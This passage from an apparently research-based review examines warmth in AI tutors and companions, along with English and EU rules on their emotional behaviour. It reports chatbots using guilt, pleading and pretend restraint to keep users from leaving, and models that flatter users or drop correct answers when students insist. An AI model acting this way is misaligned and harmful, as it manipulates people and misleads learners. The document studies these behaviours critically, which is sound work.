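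The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to "goodbye" | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
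| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger prompted some people to reply to the other messages. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain either effect. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of users said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite even after the chatbot pretended to restrain them.

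A delay of a minute or so is not dependence. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, so these tactics may prolong a session but lead people to quit the app sooner. Guilt may matter more once a bond exists. Some of the Reddit users felt guilty about leaving a character or pursuing someone at school, even though they knew the character was not real.

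Teachable agents such as Betty draw on a similar sense of responsibility in students, which is useful during a lesson. If Betty also pleaded with students not to log off, the same feeling would work against them by making it harder to stop.

### When the company changes the chatbot

Software updates let researchers study separation without causing it themselves. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues that compared 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor, and the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20 to 33 percent.

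Some of those posts were probably ordinary complaints about a worse product. Others described a chatbot that was "gone" or had become someone else. About 20 percent of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and about 15 percent of the ChatGPT posts, also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". People who post about a chatbot are likely to be unusually keen users, and using these words does not establish that they have a mental health condition. Still, ChatGPT was sold as a general assistant, so some users can grieve when a product changes even if it wasn't marketed as a companion. A school that switches suppliers in the middle of the year could cause the same reaction without having planned for it.

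### How many students seek comfort from AI

Survey results differ widely because the questions differ. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on secondary pupils in England. Nearly all of the few who used chatbots this way also had help from friends, family or professionals, but about two-thirds still wanted more support. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the American organisation Common Sense Media, which asked teenagers about AI companions in general. *One in six students use AI for comfort* (2026) appeared in Wonkhe, a British higher-education publication.

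| Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 24,000 secondary pupils in England | Using a chatbot for mental health support | 2.7% |
| Teenagers surveyed by Common Sense Media in 2025 | Having used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| Students, according to Wonkhe | Using AI for comfort | About 17% |
| British adults in Kirk's trial | Using AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |

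Trying a companion once, perhaps as a joke, is very different from seeking help with depression. None of these figures measures dependence. The English survey is somewhat reassuring about whether chatbots replace other help, since pupils mostly used them alongside it, but even 2.7 percent of that sample is about 650 pupils.

People who use a chatbot for homework help can also easily start turning to it for comfort. Of the adults in Kirk's survey who had sought company or support from AI, 68 percent had used a general-purpose chatbot, and only 5 percent had used one designed for companionship. Lindahl (2026) writes in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that many people who start using a general chatbot for other tasks turn to it for emotional support within days.

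### What carries over to pupils

Some of these findings probably apply to pupils. Adults stayed polite to a chatbot whose replies pressed them to stay. Children may find it even harder to leave, because adults constantly remind them to be polite. Updates will also change a tutor's manner, as they changed ChatGPT's.

The size of the effects is much less certain. Adults in the two trials mostly talked for five or ten minutes a day. The heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged 28 minutes a day, less than a pupil who spends half an hour on homework with a chatbot every evening. People who use companion chatbots choose them as friends or romantic partners, whereas a school chooses the tutor and a teacher may notice when something is wrong. Those differences could make dependence less likely, but a pupil who is uncomfortable with the tutor may not be free to stop using it.

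Either older or younger users could be more prone to dependence. Older adults in Fang's trial were slightly more likely to become dependent, but the sample included no children. Teenagers are still learning to handle disagreement and rejection, and an agreeable chatbot gives them little practice. But people can also use a chatbot to rehearse. One Reddit user practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the courage to confess to a crush.

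Very young children may misunderstand the relationship. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI. Some hugged it and told it they loved it. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and cheerfully changed the subject. The researchers say the affection may have been pretend play, but they worry that a child who confides in a toy may get comfort from neither the toy nor an adult. The Dutch teachers thought that children with special needs bonded more readily with robots, but also that the bond helped those children connect with people.

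Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning pupils to a warm or a plain version of the same tutor for a school year. They would record late-night use and time spent with friends, and ask pupils during a holiday whether they missed the tutor and why. If warmth raised the share of pupils with signs of dependence from 21 to 25.3 percent, about the increase Kirk and colleagues found, they would need roughly 1,500 pupils in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

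## Warmth in language-model tutors

Making a language model warmer can change its explanations as well as its tone, and some models make more factual mistakes after being trained to be warm. Researchers disagree about whether the warmth causes those mistakes. The few experiments on tone in AI feedback suggest that students often prefer warm feedback, but give little reason to expect that it improves learning.

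### Where the warmth comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. In that text, people who use friendly wording often also soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting a friend who is upset. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest that a model trained to use friendlier wording may also pick up more of these habits.

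The easiest way to make a finished model warmer is to instruct it to be warm. The developers of MathBuddy, an emotion-sensitive mathematics tutor, told their model to respond "in a useful and caring way". Developers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on sample replies in the desired style. Companies call this persona or character training when it is meant to give a model a consistent manner. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic builds its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users.

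Training on human preferences can add warmth that nobody asked for. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

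Suppose a student asks for comments on an essay with a weak argument. Reply A points out the weakness, and reply B praises the essay without mentioning it. If 60 percent of raters choose B, the reward model learns to score B above A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the language model learns to write more replies like B. Raters may choose B even if they don't want flattery, because they missed the weakness or found A unkind. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

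This outcome depends on what raters prefer when kindness and accuracy conflict. If they consistently chose a friendly reply that pointed out the weakness, the same procedure would teach the model to be both warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the problem has already reached users, since OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

### Models trained to be warmer

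To test the effect of warmth directly, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. Their instructions, included in an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every fact unchanged while validating the user's feelings, using "we", and writing as if to a trusted friend. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself, and compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of the original models.

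| Test | What it covers | Average increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Before warmth training, the models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The training raised the probability of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for any of the four tests.

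In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), warm models made 6.8 points more errors than the originals when questions contained neither an emotional cue nor a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, most models asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might start by calling it "interesting". The gap in errors grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when questions contained both an emotional cue and a false belief. Students often express a feeling and a mistake in the same message, as in "I'm hopeless at this, I think it's 2/5."

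None of these tests involved teaching. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the warm models did about as well as the originals. This suggests that a warm tutor could still do the arithmetic, but GSM8K does not test how it would respond to a discouraged student who insists on a wrong answer.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had weaker and less consistent effects. Even so, when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

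### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, using either ChatGPT's original replies or warm rewrites of them. The models trained on the original replies also became less accurate, which should not have happened if warmth caused the errors. The table shows accuracy on three of the tests that Ibrahim's group used, averaged across the three models.

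| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy fell by about 6 points either way. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

The results of both control experiments may hold for the models they tested. Ibrahim's cold-style training involved larger models, while Shi's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained on about ten times as many conversations. Small models may be easier to damage with any extra training. In either study, the rewriting could also have changed more than the tone, for example by tidying up a muddled explanation.

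A second experiment by Shi's group is less favourable to warmth. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other used a warm tone for emotional support, a direct one for mathematics and a firm one where a model might otherwise agree with a mistake. This time, uniform warmth did little harm to factual accuracy. But it lowered scores on a test of whether models under pressure stick to what they otherwise say is true, from 50 to 27 percent in one model, 31 to 22 in another and 68 to 55 in the third. The varied tone scored higher than uniform warmth in all three models, at 42, 51 and 62 percent. The experiment had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so some of the decline may again come from the retraining itself.

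Instructing models to be warm had mixed effects on their accuracy in mathematics. As Shi and colleagues made their instructions warmer, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5 to 84.6 percent. An instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts kept accuracy within about one point of the original score. With the small Llama model, the warm instruction from Ibrahim's group raised accuracy from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because its detailed wording also helped the model reason.

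Other work suggests that warmth and agreement are linked inside models but can be separated. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activations to reduce sycophancy also made it less warm. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary warmth training made models less safe, but different training data made them warmer and safer.

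The evidence shows that a model told to become warmer while preserving the facts may still become less accurate, so a developer who changes a tutor's tone needs to retest its answers, including those to discouraged students who are wrong. It does not establish, however, that a friendly tutor must be less accurate.

### Sycophancy and coldness in current models

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that newer models still give in to users. A separate language model played a user who sent the tested model five messages and put pressure on it. Another judged whether the replies favoured the user more than the evidence justified and, separately, whether they responded to what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances.

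Without special instructions, the models failed between 26 and 64 percent of the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Most commonly, they abandoned a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply, so a developer who tests only a tutor's opening response will miss most of them.

Telling the models to prioritize accuracy greatly reduced sycophancy but made many replies cold. The researchers then wrote a third instruction to be both firm and proportionately warm. The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

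| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special emphasis | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Prioritize accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The combined instruction avoided most of the coldness while cutting sycophancy by more than half in these two models. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted it to score well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also deliberately chose difficult conversations, and none of their six subject areas was schoolwork, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a tutor flatters students.

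A tutor that remembers its students may face a further problem. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models and found that personal information about a user made the models more emotionally aligned with that user. Its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they played.

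### What followed encouragement in StudyChat

In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) looked at what students wrote after a chatbot encouraged them. They used StudyChat, a public collection of 16,851 exchanges between students on an undergraduate AI course and an assistant running on GPT-4o mini. A language model labelled the exchanges, and two people checked a sample of the labels.

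The researchers found 1,718 moments when a student repeated a question or an error and then sent at least one more message. For each, they recorded whether the chatbot's reply contained encouragement or a concrete explanation, such as an example or analogy, and whether the student's next message suggested understanding.

| Feature of the reply | Understanding next, with the feature | Understanding next, without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
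|---|---|---|---|
| Example, comparison or analogy | 21.1% | 11.2% | 2.08 (1.23 to 3.51) |
| Encouragement or acknowledgement of difficulty | 10.1% | 11.9% | 1.03 (0.63 to 1.67) |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2.08 means the odds of apparent understanding were about twice as high after a concrete explanation, while a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The interval for encouragement includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm. Both features were rare, and the result for concrete explanations is based on only 19 cases of understanding.

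Replies to confused students averaged 442 words, and each additional 100 words was associated with 20 percent lower odds of understanding. Adding a sympathetic paragraph to a long answer could therefore do harm by making the explanation harder to find, although harder questions may have produced both longer replies and more confusion.

This evidence is observational, so the chatbot may have offered more encouragement to students who were in more trouble, which would hide any benefit. The analysis also looks only one message ahead, so it would miss a student who felt better and returned to the assignment the next day. "Understanding" included moving to a new topic without showing further confusion, so a student who gave up on recursion and asked about the next exercise would count as having understood it. The researchers had no test scores to check this against.

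### The LearnLM trial

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform used in British schools, measured later performance in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Their trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to receive either written hints or chat tutoring when they got the first question in a unit wrong. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a model fine-tuned for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

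| What the pupil did after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered it or a later question on the same topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row, which covers the next topic, is the best evidence of learning, because a pupil can get the same question right a second time by remembering the conversation. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors in that row was 5.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better. But the next topic came soon after the help, and the trial had no delayed test.

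The supervisors changed 926 of LearnLM's 3,617 messages, and 19.5 percent of those edits adjusted the persona or tone. These edits affected about 180 messages, or 5 percent of the total. One tutor thought LearnLM's emojis came across as "a bit fake". Another missed being able to greet a returning pupil by name, because LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions.

Changes of pace accounted for 44.3 percent of the tutors' edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood the point and wanted to move on. The tutors noticed frustration in a text chat and usually responded by changing the task, as some older emotion-sensitive systems did.

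The trial cannot show whether either kind of edit helped, because the researchers did not compare edited messages with the originals. The human tutors who worked alone were free to be personal, and their pupils did no better than LearnLM's. This suggests that a personal touch alone is not a large advantage, but LearnLM's pupils also got some of it from the edits.

### Experiments on tone

Sharmin and colleagues summarise several experiments that come close to varying only the tone of AI feedback. Omar Alsaiari and colleagues compared neutral feedback with feedback that added praise, encouragement and emojis. Jiaqi Yin and colleagues compared encouraging and neutral chatbot feedback of equal length, and recorded brain activity. Elvis Ortega-Ochoa and colleagues tested feedback that combined empathy with help on the material, so their results cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect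 of that help. A dash in the table means Sharmin and colleagues report no result.

| Experiment | Feelings and opinions | Quality of work | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsaiari and colleagues | Feedback seemed more helpful; less anger and demotivation | No clear improvement | – |
| Yin and colleagues | – | – | Better shallow retention; about the same on transfer and metacognition |
| Ortega-Ochoa and colleagues | Little overall change in motivation | – | Little overall change |

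Shallow retention means remembering material roughly as it was presented, and metacognition is awareness of one's own thinking. Yin's results therefore suggest that encouragement may help students remember a definition without helping them use it.

Students in Alsaiari's experiment were also less likely to read the longer, emotionally enriched messages to the end. A short encouraging phrase might avoid this problem, but an experimenter would have to test it separately from the emojis and extra text.

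Li Siyan and colleagues compared no emotional support, fixed support and support adapted to the student in an English-practice chatbot. They measured how supported students felt and how determined they said they were, but not how much they learned. *Decoding Student Minds* (Ben Chaabene, Hammami and Kahloul, 2025) reports less stress and moderate academic gains among 45 university students who used an emotion-sensitive agent for eight weeks. Every student used the agent, so ordinary progress in the programming course could account for some of the gains.

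Students may also respond differently to the same words depending on who they think wrote them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a human tutor gave feedback in two sessions, but participants believed the feedback in one of them came from an AI. Some said they talked more casually to the "human" and were more direct and transactional with the "AI". If students put less into the relationship when they believe the tutor is software, tactics that build rapport between people may not work as well for a chatbot.

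### Good replies and better students

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) shows why a highly rated tutor may not be an effective one. Its tutor infers a student's emotion from text and a webcam, then motivates a student who seems unhappy and challenges one who seems happy. The tutor motivates neutral students in one of the paper's descriptions and challenges them in another.

The main evaluation used 327 existing conversations between students and tutors. MathBuddy wrote the next reply in each, and a reward model compared it with a reply from the original data. Adding emotional information and teaching advice to LearnLM raised its win rate from 59 to 82 percent, the 23-point gain that Kar and colleagues emphasize. When they repeated the test with more detailed teaching instructions, the win rate was 46 percent with or without the emotional information.

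A panel of language models also rated the replies for eight qualities, including coherence, guidance and tone. The average score rose from 0.85 to 0.88 with the simpler instructions. The panel's ratings of tone matched human labels about 70 percent of the time.

The ratings may be accurate, but no student ever answered these replies. A kind, coherent reply can still be too hard for a student to follow, or explain something the student already knows, and evaluators cannot detect either problem from the reply alone. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) has the same limitation. Its human evaluators judged that responding to facial expressions did not consistently make a tutor's teaching worse, which is a useful check on the replies but does not measure learning.

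Kar and colleagues also had 30 people aged 15 to 55 use MathBuddy for two sessions of up to ten minutes, one with emotional adaptation and one without. Participants generally rated the emotional version higher, and their positive facial expressions lasted slightly longer, averaging 1.14 seconds instead of 0.93. The tutor identified emotions correctly 60 percent of the time and recognised only 15 percent of neutral states.

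Participants took a six-question test before the first session and another after the second. Each person studied geometry with one version and probability with the other, so the researchers could have compared progress on the two topics. But the paper reports no test scores, and its claim that empathetic replies enhance learning is based on facial expressions and opinions.

Students can also do better work during a lesson without learning more. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial in which AI feedback slightly improved students' essay revisions (d = 0.19), and another in which almost all the benefits for programming students disappeared once the feedback stopped. Neither trial was about tone, but a student who works harder for a friendly tutor could also lose most of the gains once the tutor is gone. To rule that out, researchers need to test students later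 without the tutor, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey.

### Which older findings hold up

Studies of language-model tutors have again found a gap between what students like and what helps them learn. Alsaiari's students preferred the warmer feedback but did not produce better work, much as students' enjoyment of AutoTutor did not correspond to how much they learned. The gap extends beyond warmth. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), people found AI feedback more motivating and satisfying than educators' feedback but learned the same amount from both.

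StudyChat is also consistent with older evidence that the kind of explanation matters more than the comforting words around it. Lehman's experiments with disagreeing characters are stronger evidence for this because she assigned the explanations at random.

AutoTutor's benefit for beginners extended to reasoning. That result has not clearly recurred, since Yin's students improved only on shallow retention. Yin's experiment did not use the same kind of sympathy, so it is not a failed replication, but there is still little evidence that sympathy aids deeper learning.

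Sycophancy is a newer risk. A language-model tutor can accept a wrong answer as right because the student keeps insisting on it. AutoTutor could not do this, although it could respond with consolation at the wrong moment.

None of these trials tested whether a language model's sympathy works better for beginners, after a first setback, or when it matches the student's feelings. They also did not test whether a friendly tutor makes students more or less likely to ask for the answer. Researchers could study all of this by having one model write the explanation and a second add a short sympathetic sentence for a randomly chosen half of the students. Keeping the explanation fixed would prevent the added warmth from changing the mathematics. A test without the tutor some weeks later would show whether the sentence had helped students learn the material.

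## Rules on emotional behaviour in educational AI

England's government has told companies to make classroom AI seem less human, but companies that ignore this face no penalty. The European Union bans software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily signals, a narrower rule that carries heavy fines. Research supports some of England's rules much better than others. For example, the evidence is much stronger for the rule against pressing pupils to stay than for the rule against a chatbot calling itself "I".

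### What England expects

England's rules appear in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges. The first version came out in January 2025. On 19 January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. It now expects products for pupils to:

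- describe what they do in terms of a system's function and avoid phrases such as "I think"
- have no name, avatar or character that suggests a person
- avoid building personal relationships or inviting pupils to talk about their feelings
- avoid flattery, and never use guilt, fear or comparisons with classmates as motivation
- let pupils leave without trying to keep them talking
- have time limits that pupils cannot bypass
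- remember only what they need for teaching or monitoring

The department makes an exception for roleplay with a time limit and a clear teaching purpose. A French tutor could play a waiter called Luc and say "I recommend the soup", as long as the screen shows where the scene begins and ends.

In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Bridget Phillipson argued that AI mimicking human social cues can lead children to trust and confide in it too much. She said research confirmed this but named no studies. The Department for Education had also interviewed experts and held discussions with more than 1,000 pupils, according to its *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

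### Guidance without penalties

Chantler-Hicks reported in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* that the standards are "non-statutory". In April 2026 the minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that the department was encouraging companies to comply and considering a consultation on a certification scheme (Bailey, *Primary Education*, 2026). Some of the standards overlap with binding law, for example on data protection, but a company can give its tutor a name and a smiling face without breaking any law.

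Since 1 September 2026, the safeguarding guidance that schools must follow has referred them to the department's AI safety document for help with filtering and monitoring. The guidance also lists harmful interactions with chatbots that simulate people as a risk to children, according to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026). This gives schools more reason to pay attention to the rules on a tutor's manner, but it doesn't make all of them compulsory.

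The government had earlier rejected amendments that would have put standards for classroom technology into law (5Rights Foundation, *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*). In November it instead set out plans for the certification scheme. Lucas (2026) writes in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department would run the scheme itself, and that participation could become a legal requirement if too few companies join. Companies would have to design products to minimise emotional or developmental harm, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

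Certifiers would need to agree on what the standards mean. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited people to invent products that meet the standards, break them or fall somewhere in between. In January, Tim Davies wrote in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that he suspected many tools in schools would not yet comply.

Ministers may not want schools to use these products at all. A week after the department published its proposals, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) attributed the view in its title to Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education. The standards cover chatbots and personal tutors, so if Waugh meant all chatbots, he opposes schools' use of products for which his department is writing safety rules.

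### Does the word "I" matter?

Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, question whether the pronoun makes a chatbot seem human, and whether seeming human causes unhealthy relationships. Owen Henkel helped build Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. His team focused on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult.

One of the two studies they discuss, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), tested the pronoun directly. It showed 1,485 American adults answers from a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and replied in text alone or in text and speech. According to a summary of the study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), speech made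 the chatbot seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, but the pronoun had no "across-the-board" effect.

That wording allows for an effect in some circumstances, so Hills and Henkel slightly overstate the result when they say that "I" made no difference. The participants were at least 18, and they rated a chatbot's answers instead of using it for months. Adults aged 18 to 26 found the chatbot less human than older adults did, but this doesn't tell us how a seven-year-old would see it.

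The other study, a month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, compared voices and text but did not vary the pronoun. After adjustment for time spent, voice users were no more dependent than text users. Speech may therefore make a chatbot seem more human without making people more dependent on it.

The department's list of humanlike features to avoid includes the pronoun "I" but not speech, although speech had the clearer effect in Cohn's experiment. A ban on "I" has the practical advantage that a certifier can search transcripts for the word. But a company could easily follow the rule and miss its purpose with a message such as "This system missed you yesterday," which avoids "I" but is still an attempt to build a relationship.

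The rule also excludes some harmless politeness. It would allow the blunt hint "Save it now" but not "I would save the factory now", one of the gentler hints that Wang and colleagues tested in the factory simulation. A designer could still use "Do you want to save the factory now?"

### Evidence for the other rules

The rule against inviting personal conversation has some support. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and empathy in conversations with 115 adults. Participants felt more connected to the chatbot when they discussed personal topics. But people can feel connected to a chatbot without depending on it, and the two month-long trials had different results on whether personal topics increase dependence.

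The table gives the closest evidence for the department's other main rules.

| Rule | Closest evidence | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| No names, avatars or characters | Characters slightly improve learning on average | That characters make pupils dependent |
| No personal relationships | A warmer chatbot slightly increased possible signs of dependence in adults | That this later harms people, or happens in children |
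| No flattery | Current models often give in when users insist on a mistake | How much this reduces pupils' learning |
| No guilt or fear | Scooter's anger had no clear benefit | What happens when a tutor uses guilt for months |
| No prolonging of sessions | Adults stayed longer when a chatbot resisted their goodbyes | Whether children stay longer still |
| Time limits | Heavier users were more dependent | That limiting their time would help |

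The rule on goodbyes has the strongest support because De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's replies. It also has little downside, since pupils who have decided to stop gain nothing from messages pleading with them to stay. The rule on characters has a greater downside because it could remove a small learning benefit to prevent a harm that researchers have not measured.

Time limits are harder to judge. The department requires suppliers to set one but doesn't say how long it should be, so a very long limit might comply. When time runs out, the product must end the session, and the pupil can't continue until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason, but a pupil who is halfway through a proof at home may open another chatbot instead.

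The department also discourages "persistent questioning" without a clear teaching purpose. Supervisors in the LearnLM trial often had to stop the tutor from asking more questions after a pupil had understood the point. A certifier could reasonably call those questions either good teaching or a way to prolong the session.

A tutor can still praise good work under the ban on flattery. The department's example of flattery is "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" Telling a pupil that the common denominator is correct gives useful information. A completion badge is also acceptable, provided the tutor doesn't tie it to the pupil's worth or social status.

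### Watching for feelings without asking about them

A tutor that follows the standards must not invite pupils to talk about their feelings, but it must detect when they do. The department expects products to look for negative emotional language, late-night use, sudden increases in requests for help and reluctance to end a session. Products should direct a distressed pupil to human help and report signs of dependence or danger to the school's safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection.

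The two requirements are compatible if the tutor only listens. A pupil who writes "no one will help me" has raised the subject unprompted. Ambiguous messages are harder to handle, such as "I can't do this any more", which could be about fractions or something much worse. A teacher would ask what the pupil meant. A cautious developer might forbid the tutor to ask, because the question invites a personal disclosure. The tutor would then be left to send an alert based on a guess.

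When a tutoring system flags a pupil as seriously distressed, it will often be wrong, because serious distress is rare. Suppose 1,000 pupils use a tutor in a week and 10 are in serious distress. If the detector flags 80 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Wrongly flagging only 1 percent would cut the false alarms to about 10, but more than half of all alarms would still be false.

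The department's tiered response makes these mistakes less harmful. A link to a support page does little harm to a pupil who was only complaining about homework, whereas a report to the safeguarding lead may result in an awkward conversation. The department also wants teachers to receive reports on each pupil's emotional engagement that don't directly disclose what the pupil wrote. This protects privacy but gives the teacher less information to judge whether an alarm is justified.

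Pupils might also confide less if they know the tutor reports them. Under British data protection guidance, which the standards cite, children should know when software is monitoring them. A pupil who wants to keep something private could turn to an ordinary chatbot, where nobody at school would see it.

The department wants replies to distressed pupils to be supportive but "non-validating". This probably means that a tutor should not endorse a pupil's harmful beliefs, such as "everyone would be better off without me". A developer who reads it as a ban on acknowledging feelings could produce a much colder tutor. The University of Cambridge describes a five-year-old who told an AI toy "I love you", and the toy reminded the child to follow the guidelines. A tutor could meet the standards without treating affection as misconduct by replying, "This is a computer program, so it can't love people.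 Who would you like to tell about your day?"

### The EU ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act bans the sale or use of AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

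The ban is much narrower than its wording suggests. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply that limit to the ban. Software may therefore infer that a pupil is angry from the words in a message, but not from the pupil's face, voice or typing rhythm.

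MathBuddy, which uses both text and a webcam, would have to switch off the webcam in a German classroom but could keep estimating emotions from messages. Yet a pupil who types "I hate this and I hate myself" gives the tutor more sensitive information than one who frowns. The Act's separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting children's vulnerabilities still apply to text-based tutors if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

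Detectors that use a tutor's log are harder to classify. Wrong answers and requests for hints are probably not biometric data, but a detector that also uses the rhythm of a pupil's typing could fall under the ban.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so a school could not cite it to justify a camera that detects boredom. The guidelines allow emotion recognition in roleplay for training actors or teachers, provided the results cannot affect their assessment. They also say that the ban applies to a language app that recognises emotions if a school requires its pupils to use it, but not if an adult chooses to use it.

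The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, left the ban in place, so schools still may not use cameras to detect boredom. The amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Emotion recognition that qualifies for an exception counts as high-risk, so the companies that sell it have longer to prepare.

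A company that sells the same tutor in England and the EU can meet both sets of rules by looking for distress only in what pupils write. If it also listened for distress in their voices, it would have to argue in the EU that it was protecting life or health.

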